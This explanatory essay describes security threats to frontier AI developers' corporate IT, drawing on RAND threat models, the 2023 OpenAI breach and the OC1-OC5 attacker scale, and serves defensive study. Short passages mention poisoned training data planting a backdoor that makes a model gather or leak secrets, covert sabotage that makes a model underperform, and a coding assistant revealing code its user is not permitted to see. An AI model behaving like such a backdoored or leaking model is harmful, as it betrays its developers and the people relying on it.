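# Why the corporate IT systems of frontier AI developers are a security target

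## The two computer environments of an AI laboratory

A frontier AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at least as capable as the best existing ones. Its staff use office computers to write documents, answer email and file expenses, as they would at any large employer. The company also runs some of the world's largest computing installations, where it builds the models.

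The corporate IT environment consists of the laptops, phones, email, chat, documents, login services and business software that staff use for daily work. The research environment consists of the clusters, code repositories and storage in which the developer trains, tests and keeps its models. A cluster is a large group of computers connected to work as one machine, and a code repository is a shared store of program files with a history of every change. An intruder may attack the corporate IT environment for its own contents or as a way into the research environment, which staff reach through corporate systems.

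### What each environment holds

OpenAI's job advertisement *Principal Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* lists the physical parts of the company's research and production environments: clusters of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation), capacity in several commercial clouds, data centres, networks and storage. These environments hold training data, experimental code and, most importantly, model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The weights are stored in a file that a computer can copy like any other, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

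The weights of leading models take up terabytes, or thousands of gigabytes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American policy research organisation RAND. They also exist in more than one place, and the report distinguishes five settings in which they need protection: training, research, use inside the company, service to the public, and installation on a customer's own premises.

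The corporate environment is more varied. Another job advertisement, Anthropic's *Security Engineer Lead, Corporate Security*, makes the corporate security team responsible for people, devices, office networks, business software and company data, in effect everything outside production infrastructure. Security engineers call the devices people work on, such as laptops and phones, endpoints. A later advertisement for the same team, *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026), explains why office security matters at the company that makes the Claude models: "Everything that makes Claude what it is sits behind that environment."

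Much of the material on the corporate systems is ordinary business documents, such as contracts, personnel files and product plans. At an AI developer, the documents and chat threads on these systems also contain algorithmic insights, which are techniques or know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives examples including new model designs, ways of cleaning training data, methods of improving a model after its main training, and techniques for running a finished model faster. An insight may begin as an experiment on a cluster and appear in a slide deck the same day.

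Developers connect the two environments because researchers need both, often within the same hour. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), a post on the design of its training supercomputers, acknowledges a conflict between the need to protect model weights and algorithmic secrets and the need to give researchers enough access to work productively. The most drastic remedy is an air gap, meaning no network connection to the outside. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, proposes one. Staff could then reach the research network only from inside specially built secure facilities. The arrangement in OpenAI's 2024 post is much looser and lets researchers in over an encrypted network connection.

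### A researcher's day

The example here is a researcher at an imaginary developer whose controls resemble those that OpenAI published in 2024 and those that Anthropic described in a May 2025 report on its safeguards. Real developers will differ in the details, some of which they do not publish.

The researcher starts by unlocking a company laptop. The company manages this laptop, controlling which programs may run and checking that updates are installed. The laptop is part of the researcher's credentials, since Anthropic wants staff to reach company systems only from managed devices, each tied to the right person. The corporate IT environment therefore contributes to research access by certifying the laptop before the researcher types a password into any website.

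The researcher then logs in by entering a password and touching a physical security key. The identity provider, the central service that checks who a user is and confirms their identity to other systems, accepts both. Under single sign-on, this one login opens many applications. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* also require outside firms to use single sign-on whenever a person logs in to internal systems, and to have the identity provider ask for more than one proof of identity. After the login, the browser stores a session token, a piece of data that proves the user has already logged in, so that applications do not ask for the password again. Without a further check, an application that receives a valid token will admit whoever sent it.

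The login is the broadest point at which corporate IT grants access to the research environment. OpenAI built the identity layer of its research infrastructure on Entra ID, a commercial Microsoft service that many companies use for office logins. *Software Engineer, Identity Infrastructure Engineering*, an OpenAI job advertisement, lists Research and IT among the teams that its identity engineers work with.

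The researcher then reads a design document that proposes a change to the training method and explains why the previous attempt failed. The document gives no access to the clusters, but anyone who can read it learns this without entering the research environment. The same is true of the chat channel, where the researcher posts a graph from an overnight run and a colleague suggests what went wrong. In both cases, knowledge has moved from the research environment into business software.

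Around midday the researcher pushes code, which means sending changes from the laptop to the shared repository. The repository, which is part of the research environment, accepts the changes because the laptop presents a valid credential. Corporate IT again grants the access, this time to write as well as read. At OpenAI, more than one person must approve a change to infrastructure code before it joins the version in use. An automated pipeline builds and tests the code without anyone logging in, because it has a service account, a login for software instead of a person.

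To start a training job, the researcher first connects the laptop to the clusters' private network through a VPN, an encrypted link across the public internet. This access depends on the device and login that corporate IT supplied. The researcher also needs permission to run the job. OpenAI's staff request permissions through an internal service, AccessManager, which sends each request to the approvers named in company policy. Permission for sensitive resources expires after a set period. Once the job is running, it reads training data and writes new weights to storage, while network rules block outgoing traffic except to approved destinations.

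Permission to train a model does not automatically include permission to copy its weights. OpenAI requires several people to approve access to the storage that contains model weights. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights must present a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation, and the access then expires. Anthropic argues that this makes the takeover of any one account less likely to expose the weights. That is plausible, and the controls are a serious obstacle to an attacker who controls a single laptop. But the approver also works from a company device, so the controls are weaker against an attacker who has compromised both machines.

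An intruder can try to follow the researcher's path, moving from the first system entered to others inside the organisation (lateral movement) and then transferring stolen data out (exfiltration). Anthropic's list of six attack routes roughly follows this order, starting with employees' laptops and phones, continuing with ways to widen limited access, and ending with exfiltration.

### Confidentiality, integrity and catastrophic risk

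Security specialists usually distinguish between harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can see the information, so a thief who copies a file of weights breaches it even if the original is untouched. Integrity means that nobody alters anything unnoticed. An intruder can breach it by secretly changing a line of the training code, without taking any files. Availability means that systems work when people need them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to all three for its critical assets, which include weights, training data and customer data.

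Breaches of integrity can be hard to spot. The security researcher Lisa Thiergart, a co-leader of the group behind the draft standard, warned in a talk that covert sabotage might at first have only a gradual effect, such as making a model underperform and waste a developer's resources (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). The draft standard also covers training inputs, because an attacker could use them to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen signal triggers.

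The theft of an AI model is a public concern as well as a commercial one because the model might help someone cause harm. While a model runs on the developer's own machines, the developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, watch how people use it and close accounts. A thief who runs the weights elsewhere escapes the monitoring and, as Thiergart pointed out, can also remove the safety training. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* singles out the misuse of models to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

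The severity of a theft depends on the model. When Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined that the model was dangerous enough to need them, and it described the step as a precaution. By June 2026, the company had proposed a legal definition of catastrophic risk. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model, including its storage, will contribute to significant death, injury or damage. The framework's list of critical safety incidents includes unauthorised exfiltration and malicious modification of a model's weights, so it covers both confidentiality and integrity.

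### From model weights to a wider set of assets

A threat model sets out what an organisation protects, who might attack it, and how. What AI laboratories protect has changed since 2023. In July of that year, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* urged governments and laboratories to protect advanced models, their weights "and the research that feeds into them". At the time, the research received much less public attention than the weights.

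RAND's 2024 report did much to set that emphasis on weights, and it gave two reasons. The first was the damage that a theft would do. Weights are the product of everything expensive in a model's development: computing power, data and improvements in method. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture (its structure before training), which the weights themselves may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND estimated the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

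The other reason was that weights looked possible to defend. A file of several terabytes is slow to move and fairly easy to monitor, and most people who use a model never need to read the whole file, so a developer can put it behind an interface that resists copying. An architecture is far smaller, and many engineers need to know it, any of whom could memorize it. Training data often comes from public sources. RAND accepted that source code, architecture and the integrity of models mattered to security, but left them out of its study.

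Developers also gave priority to weights in their own publications. OpenAI called unreleased weights "paramount" among the assets in its research environment. Anthropic built its 2025 security standard around weights, while noting that its wider programme also covered other intellectual property and customer data. The two environments were not always fully separate, even for weights. In May 2025 Thiergart said that some researchers still had weights on their laptops, though she expected this to become less common. In the same talk she said that the theft of algorithmic secrets had been discussed less, although a secret of a few lines of code is much harder to secure.

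In RAND's 2026 report on that neglected problem, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that insights can't be protected the way weights can, because no single place contains them. A training recipe, for example, exists as code, as internal documentation and as knowledge in its developers' minds, so a thief can copy the files, steal the document or get a developer to reveal the recipe in conversation. Important insights can also be brief. Participants in the RAND study thought that an idea as valuable as the attention mechanism, the core of the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

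These conclusions rest largely on the judgement of 20 specialists, whom RAND consulted in a May 2025 workshop and follow-up interviews, and on a review of published work. They are not based on measurements of where any developer's secrets are stored. The central claim hardly needs such measurements, because researchers who work together have to write things down and talk to one another, and they do both on laptops, in shared documents and in chat.

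Defenders therefore need to harden the many endpoints where insights are likely to turn up, and to reduce both the number of such endpoints and how much each contains. The main tool for this reduction is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person and system can reach only the part they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it the organising principle of their scheme, but they doubt that any developer could isolate its insights completely.

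The RAND team dealt mainly with confidentiality. Thiergart and colleagues go further in their draft standard, which lists as critical assets the most capable models, the data that goes into them, their outputs, research, and software. The standard still gives the weights the tightest protection. In its design, systems that need direct access to weights sit in separate enclaves that run only approved code, and AI models run research experiments elsewhere on the network.

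## What an intruder could take or misuse without reaching the weights

An intruder who can read only a developer's email, chat and documents cannot copy its model weights, but can still learn how the developer builds its models. With the right staff account, the intruder might also use unreleased models, collect compromising facts about employees or alter records that staff rely on. In 2023, a hacker took research ideas from OpenAI's office software. Several of the other dangers have no well-documented cases, so the argument for taking them seriously depends on what corporate systems are likely to contain.

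### What counts as an algorithmic insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort algorithmic insights by the stage of a model's life at which they apply. Training insights change a model's design or how it learns. They include the transformer (the design behind modern language models) and scaling laws (formulas that predict how performance improves with more computing power, more data and larger models). Post-training insights improve a model after its main training, usually at low cost. Low-rank adaptation, for example, adapts a model to a new task by training a small set of added numbers and leaving the original ones unchanged. Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or better in use. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts text and a large one checks it, which takes less time than having the large model write everything.

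These examples all come from published papers, so they illustrate the kind of thing a thief might want without revealing what developers are hiding now. The RAND team counted practical know-how as well as big ideas, and noted in its workshop analysis that it is important to know what does not work. Failed experiments rarely appear in a paper or a product, but researchers discuss them with one another, at most companies in chat and internal write-ups.

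How easily an insight leaks depends on its size, who has access to it, the medium that holds it and how much outsiders can observe. A person can memorise a tuning trick, but a custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Each person who needs an insight for their work is someone an intruder could deceive or whose laptop they could break into. Whether the insight is held in source code, a slide deck or somebody's memory determines which kinds of theft can succeed. Outsiders can see that a model reasons at length before answering, but they may be unable to detect a subtle change in training.

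Corporate IT mainly affects who can see an insight and where it is recorded. When someone posts an insight in a research channel, every member can see it, and it may stay in the archive for years. Breaking in makes the most sense for insights that outsiders cannot observe, since a rival can learn a good deal about other insights by studying the product.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add two properties that affect an insight's value to a thief. Transferability is how well an insight works on other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it remains an advantage before someone replaces it with a better method or discovers it independently. They saw no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, so a developer can't count on its best ideas being too large to steal.

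### What a stolen insight is worth

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much computation, or compute, it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that this amount halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is nearly a threefold gain each year, with a range of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold across the interval.

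Ho and colleagues concluded that growth in compute contributed even more to performance over the same period than better algorithms did. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training compute for frontier models grows about fivefold a year. Multiplied by a threefold gain from algorithms, this raises "effective compute", which is compute adjusted for better methods, more than tenfold a year.

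These are averages for a whole field, so they indicate scale rather than the value of any one secret. A technique that halved the compute needed for training would equal about eight months of average progress. It would save $100 million on a $200 million training run, which is roughly the reported cost of training Google's Gemini Ultra. Anthropic's chief executive used the same figure in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, when he spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they "may be succeeding". The arithmetic makes his figure plausible, but he gave no example of a theft, and he was arguing at the time for more government help in protecting companies like his own.

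An intruder who steals a training method still has to train a model with it, but can apply it to every model they build afterwards. A thief with stolen weights can run and adapt the model immediately, without doing any research, but has only that model, and newer ones will overtake it. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard some insights as strategically more valuable than any single model.

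One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training steers the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. A thief who had obtained the core techniques before researchers published them would have had no finished model to deploy, but could have made any language model they trained much easier to use and better at following its users' intentions. That advantage would have carried over to each later generation of models.

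The example is hypothetical, and the RAND team did not try to estimate the damage from the theft of any particular insight. Its panel was better placed to judge how insights leak than what they are worth, because RAND lists only one of the 20 participants under AI research, compared with four under security engineering, four under security leadership and three under human intelligence (spying that works through people).

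### Models, software flaws and safeguards

Staff use new models before the public does, to write code, run experiments and look for faults. An intruder with a staff login might be able to do the same. The developer can end this by closing the account, so the intruder gains less than a thief who has the weights. But the intruder needs no chips, because the model runs on the developer's own machines, and an internal version may lack some of the restrictions that a company adds before release. Unauthorised users have already gained access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with restricted availability, which is evidence that outsiders want withheld models and can sometimes reach them. Claims about what a hostile state or criminal group could achieve through a hijacked staff account still rest on reasoning rather than evidence.

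An intruder could also take a newer kind of asset, records of flaws in other organisations' software. In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Goldstein describes how Mythos broke into software infrastructure that experts had believed to be among the most secure ever built, and doubts that defenders will protect everything vulnerable in time. A developer that finds such flaws has to record them and tell the software's makers. Until the makers issue a fix, the records would help anyone trying to break into the software.

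Information about undisclosed software flaws is valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. They also cite *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, which found that an average of 6.9 years passed between an exploit developer's discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure by someone else. AI models that search for flaws will probably shorten that interval, but a thief would need only days or weeks to use one. AI developers don't publish where they store records of such flaws, so it is an inference that they keep them in email or business software.

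Details of safeguards and tests would help someone get around them. Dario Amodei gave the example of a user who asks for dangerous biological instructions and claims to need them for a university course. The model has to detect the excuse. Notes from the company's testers on which excuses had worked would save an attacker a lot of trial and error.

There is some evidence that planning documents of this kind are kept in ordinary office software. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that he had written a paper on future preparedness, safety and security measures as a Google document and shared it with three outside researchers. He said the internal version linked to internal slides and mentioned a future computing cluster, a reference he removed from the copy he shared. An intruder who got into his account could have read the internal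 version. It is not publicly known whether developers keep detailed test results in the same places. The idea that an attacker could use such results to defeat a safeguard is a reasonable conjecture.

Corporate systems also hold personnel files and private messages, which can reveal who knows a secret, who is short of money and who is angry with management. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list bribery, extortion and seduction among the ways to obtain insights, and their workshop participants consistently treated human intelligence as the most serious category of threat. That assessment is expert judgement, but the evidence that intruders can get such records is more direct. The security startup Cathedral said in October 2026 that it had reached salary records and internal messages at Anthropic.

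Messages that seemed harmless when they were sent can be damaging later. According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI searched his digital records before firing him and cited a direct message he had sent to a colleague five or six months earlier. An intruder with the same access could run a similar search to find someone to blackmail.

Tampering is the least documented of these dangers. Developers base some of their most important decisions on test results. Under Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, as Dario Amodei described it, the company must adopt stricter protections when tests show that a model has reached a more dangerous level. Someone who altered the results in a report could make a dangerous model look safe, and the company might release it with too little protection. The original logs on the cluster would still contain the real results, so the deception would last only until someone compared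 them with the report.

Changing training code or data normally requires access to the research environment, although a researcher's laptop may provide it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an attack in which an adversary poisons training data to plant a backdoor that makes the finished model gather or leak secrets. They report that security staff at frontier developers are increasingly concerned about this attack. The rest of the case for worrying about tampering is almost entirely reasoning about what an intruder could do.

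### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, citing two people who knew about it and spoke anonymously. The Star carried the Times report as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

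OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They thought the hacker was a private individual and knew of no link to a foreign state, so they did not treat the theft as a threat to national security. OpenAI did not report it to the FBI or to any other police body.

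The reason for not telling the public fits stolen research less well than an ordinary data breach, where disclosure mainly lets people protect themselves after someone has stolen their data. A leaked training method may help a rival or a foreign state even if customers have nothing to protect. The belief that the hacker was acting alone is also less reassuring than it sounds because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, a thief who can't use an insight may sell it to someone who can.

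Aschenbrenner said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or key algorithmic secrets. He said a major security incident a few weeks later prompted him to send the memo to some board members. The human resources department then gave him a formal warning. OpenAI fired him in 2024, and he says the company told him the memo was a major reason.

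OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. In a statement quoted in Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*, a spokeswoman also rejected his description of the company's security and the incident, "which we addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company".

Aschenbrenner said the incident happened after he wrote a memo as an OpenAI employee, but OpenAI said it happened before he joined. The Times treated both accounts as referring to the 2023 intrusion. Either they describe different incidents or someone has the order wrong, and outsiders cannot tell which without a detailed report from the company.

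The dispute does not change the fact that employees had put design details into a messaging system and a hacker took them without entering the research environment. The value of those details is much less clear, because the Times report does not identify them or mention any use the hacker made of them.

### How much does the theft of an insight matter?

AI research moves quickly, and a stolen technique may be out of date before the thief has built anything with it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, though others may do so for years. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, gave one company an advantage only briefly. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that OpenAI had introduced the approach within the previous six months. By then DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had published its own version.

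The transformer lasted far longer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) attributed 88% of the gains in language model efficiency they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one step at a time. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Most of the smaller changes they tested improved efficiency less than twofold.

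A thief who steals a single technique will probably get something minor that soon loses its value. Someone who can read a developer's research channels for a year has a better chance of finding an important one, and will see new techniques as they replace old ones. Stolen weights also become obsolete. *Lock Down the Labs*, part of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, argued in 2024 that few people need to care about the theft of GPT-4's weights, but that laboratories were already developing the methods for far more powerful systems, and that those methods need strong protection years before the weights do.

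A thief also needs chips, data and skilled engineers, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support this. Earlier work by Ho and colleagues had implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The Gundlach team removed modern improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform equally well. At that scale, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain, even after allowing for innovations they had not tested. The improvements also overlapped, so together they gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

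The team then trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the researchers raised the performance target, and they calculated that it would have been about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. The same idea is therefore more useful to someone with more computers. The largest model had only 29 million parameters, or learned numbers, so the conclusions about frontier systems depend on extrapolation. If they hold, most training secrets would be of little use to a hobbyist but could greatly help a rival company or a state with a large cluster.

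This complicates Aschenbrenner's further claim that the coming breakthroughs would matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times larger. At the average pace Ho and colleagues measured, algorithmic progress takes a little over two years to produce a tenfold gain and almost four and a half years to produce a hundredfold one. The claim could be true for a thief who was several years behind and stole everything at once, but even that thief would need a large cluster to get the full benefit.

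Some insights take far fewer resources to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out post-training and inference methods, which a small team, or even one person, could apply to a public base model. DeepSeek shows what a capable organisation can do with limited resources. According to the RAND team, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite using about a tenth of the compute and budget, partly because of algorithmic innovations. Neither RAND nor Dario Amodei presents DeepSeek as a case of theft.

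Amodei thought DeepSeek's costs were unremarkable because the price of a given level of performance was already falling about fourfold a year. The costs are also hard to compare. DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million covered only the final training run of V3, and RAND cites analysts who put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million. Amodei also argued that better algorithms make chips more important, because the same number of chips then produces a better model. If he is right, a country short of chips can do less with a stolen algorithmic insight, but it also has a strong motive to steal one.

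Another objection is that some of what developers keep secret might do more good if it were public. In 2024 Meta was sharing its designs freely. According to The Star, it considered the dangers of the technology slight and believed that openness let engineers across the industry find and fix problems. The publication of RLHF supports this view to some extent, since it allowed many developers to make their models more helpful and easier to direct.

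Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights developers should share. They note that spreading a technique for better medical reasoning has very different consequences from spreading one that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to develop. Most insights are less specific and make AI more capable or cheaper. The RAND team calls it "highly contested" whether society gains when these insights spread, and the answer may change as AI advances.

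In 2024 Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, discussed with The Times whether the company's then-latest technology could do great harm in someone else's hands. She said Anthropic's answer was "No, probably not". She allowed that the technology might later speed up a bad actor's work, but called this "really speculative". Less than a year later, Dario Amodei said Anthropic's models were approaching the point where they could help an unskilled person do weapons-related work that had previously required a doctorate in virology.

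Theft is also a poor way to get the benefits of openness. When a developer publishes a method, everyone can examine it, including people who might find its faults or prepare defences against its misuse. A spy or competitor who steals the method has good reason to keep it secret. People who want research shared more widely can, without contradiction, want developers to publish more of it and to keep intruders out of their internal systems.

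## Who the attackers are and what threat models emphasise

OpenAI's executives attributed the 2023 theft to a private individual, while Aschenbrenner's memo warned of foreign actors. Controls that stop a lone hacker may barely slow an intelligence service, so a developer has to decide which attackers to plan for before it can judge whether its defences are good enough.

RAND's two reports each contain a detailed threat model for frontier developers, one covering the theft of weights and the other the theft of algorithmic insights. For each model, the researchers first described attackers by their resources, then listed the routes an attacker could take, and finally asked experts which attackers could manage which routes. They used the answers to help judge how much protection a developer would need against each kind of attacker.

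### Five levels of attacker

RAND (2024) placed attacks on a single scale of "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5, to allow comparison between attackers as different as a hobbyist and a national spy agency. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (2026) kept the scale unchanged.

| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
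| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure or, for an insider, access |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored group on a standard operation | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
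| OC5 | Top state on a top-priority operation | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The figures describe a single operation, so one organisation can appear at several levels. A capable hacking group works at OC2 when it attacks whoever happens to be vulnerable, and may reach OC3 when it spends months on one company. Budgets grow tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5, so a company that reliably stops OC2 attacks may still be a long way from stopping OC3 attacks.

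RAND judged that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A developer could therefore face an OC4 operation, the equivalent of 100 specialists, without being among any state's top priorities. To show the scale of state hacking, RAND cited a press report that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. It also inferred from testimony by Christopher Wray, then FBI director, that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Wray was speaking to a congressional appropriations committee, which gave him a reason to stress the threat. Neither figure measures how many operations target AI companies.

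Insiders fit awkwardly on RAND's scale. A disgruntled employee doesn't have a ten-person team or a million dollars, but may already have access to material that an outside gang would spend months trying to reach. RAND put insiders in OC3 because robust protection against them takes about as much investment as protection against a crime syndicate, although the specific measures only partly overlap.

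This grouping makes sense for corporate IT, where an outsider who takes over a staff account gains much of an insider's access. RAND noted that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who impersonate them. But a company can spend heavily on keeping gangs out of its network, believe it has dealt with OC3, and remain exposed to its own staff.

### Nine categories of attack

RAND's 2024 catalogue lists 38 routes, which it calls attack vectors. RAND generally required evidence that a route had been used in a successful real-world attack. It also accepted routes that most of the commenting experts considered new but likely, and a few for which several experts vouched that secret cases existed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the catalogue to algorithmic insights and listed 44 routes in the same nine categories. The table below adds an example of each category from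 the corporate side of a developer.

| Category | Routes in 2024 | Routes in 2026 | Corporate example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | An intruder exploits outdated software on a researcher's laptop |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 | An employee gives a password to a caller posing as a colleague |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | 2 | A flaw in the login system lets an intruder forge a credential |
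| Bypassing access controls | 3 | 2 | A wrong setting leaves a document store open to the internet |
| AI-specific routes | 5 | 5 | A coding assistant reveals code that its user has no permission to open |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | A former employee describes a training method to a rival |
| Unexpected access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | A hijacked conference-room microphone records a research meeting |
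| Physical access to systems | 7 | 9 | A stranger reads a laptop screen at a conference |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Attackers compromise the company that provides the chat software |

Much of the difference between the RAND team's lists of 38 and 44 attack routes comes from how the researchers divided up the subject, so the increase is not a good measure of growing danger. The team says all 38 earlier routes carried over and six were new, but only about 30 match by name across the two lists. Password guessing and bulk access to zero-days are among the routes missing from the later list. Seduction and leaks through coding assistants appear only in the later list, but the team does not count them among the six new routes.

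The number of routes that give unexpected access to data or networks rose from three to nine, mostly because the 2026 team added forms of surveillance. A photograph of a screen is at most a small step towards stealing the weights, but it can be enough to steal an idea.

Neither report separates attack routes through the corporate environment from those through the research environment, and many routes can run through both. The clearest corporate cases involve stolen logins, staff devices, misconfigured services, suppliers of office software, and stray copies of sensitive material, such as email attachments and drafts of conference talks. Other routes, such as breaking into specialised security hardware or crossing an air gap, mainly concern the research environment.

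Whether an attack counts as a success depends on what the attacker is trying to steal. In 2024 RAND gave the example of an attacker who runs code on a random company device with no useful permissions. RAND did not count this as a success, because the attacker was no closer to the weights. But if the device belonged to a researcher who kept a training recipe in a local folder, the same attacker would already have stolen the recipe. A threat model built around weights will therefore tend to underrate office systems.

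### Routes that even amateurs can use

The experts RAND consulted for its 2026 report judged several attack routes feasible at every level, including OC1. The report's examples are exposed credentials, misconfiguration, former employees, social engineering and software supply chain compromises, all of which bear directly on corporate IT. RAND concluded that these routes work mainly because of human and process failures by the defender, and require little technical sophistication from the attacker.

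Attackers can get in by using credentials that somebody has exposed. If a programmer pastes a secret key into a file and the file goes into a shared repository, anyone who finds it can use the key. RAND's 2024 report cited an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes submitted to the code-sharing site GitHub contained an unprotected secret. It also cited a finding that 57% of employees write passwords on sticky notes. Misconfiguration is similar, since the attacker only has to find a system that somebody left open. More than 11% of reported American data breaches involved unintentional disclosure by the organisation itself.

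These figures describe workplaces and programmers in general. A password on a sticky note is less of a risk at a frontier developer that requires physical security keys. Credentials left in code may be a bigger risk there than elsewhere, because AI research uses many cloud services that each require them.

In social engineering, an attacker tricks staff into helping with an attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers may be unusually easy to approach, because their culture values openness and there are many plausible reasons to ask them technical questions. Remote work removes some informal checks, such as asking a colleague across the room whether an odd email is really from them. Former employees are also targets, partly because they often don't recognise that what they remember is proprietary.

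The explanation fits the software supply chain less well. AI developers build on large amounts of open-source code, and an attacker can plant malware in it. In December 2022, attackers replaced torchtriton, a component of a preview version of the AI software PyTorch, with a malicious package that took sensitive data from the machines that installed it. A company that installs such a package may have followed normal practice, and though it could have checked more carefully, the original failure was someone else's. The panel considered hardware much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers to compromise, because that takes physical access or relationships with manufacturers.

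An amateur who can use one route may still be unable to carry out the whole theft, because each route is a single technique and real campaigns usually combine several. Stealing insights may take fewer techniques, though. If hundreds of staff have access to a research channel, deceiving one of them could be enough.

The 2023 theft at OpenAI is consistent with this. If the hacker really was a private individual, the attack was probably OC1 or OC2. How the hacker got in is not public, so we can't confirm from this case which of the easy routes matters most.

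### How the experts produced their ratings

Twenty experts contributed to the 2026 ratings, ten by attending the May 2025 workshop and ten separately. Participants received worksheets two weeks beforehand, and the researchers later interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The experts answered yes or no to whether a route was feasible. The researchers combined the answers and converted them to a scale from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility).

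That conversion makes the scores easy to misread, because they measure agreement among the experts more directly than they measure the difficulty of an attack. If every expert thinks an amateur could just about manage an attack, all of them answer yes and it gets a high score. If half the panel considers an attack trivial and the other half considers it impossible, it gets a middling score, although nobody thinks it is moderately difficult.

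The report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers compartmentalisation, and the report's list of tables includes no table of scores. Readers can see which routes the team singled out, but not how close the other routes' scores were or how much the panel disagreed.

RAND's 2024 ratings drew on a broader group of 32 interviewees, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies, eight of whom worked in security. The experts estimated feasibility directly on the five-point scale and then commented on draft scores. Most commented on fewer than half of the routes. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes each published score as a conceptual centre of expert opinion, not a mathematical average. RAND also rejected any claim that an attack was infeasible for a group already known to have carried it out.

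Each of RAND's 2024 scores roughly represents the chance that a single operation at a given level would succeed with a given technique. The scores assume the victim is an average technology company with only the defences that are available everywhere. A frontier developer in 2026 probably has better defences but is also a more attractive target, so the scores can help it decide what to check first but don't measure how likely it is to suffer a theft.

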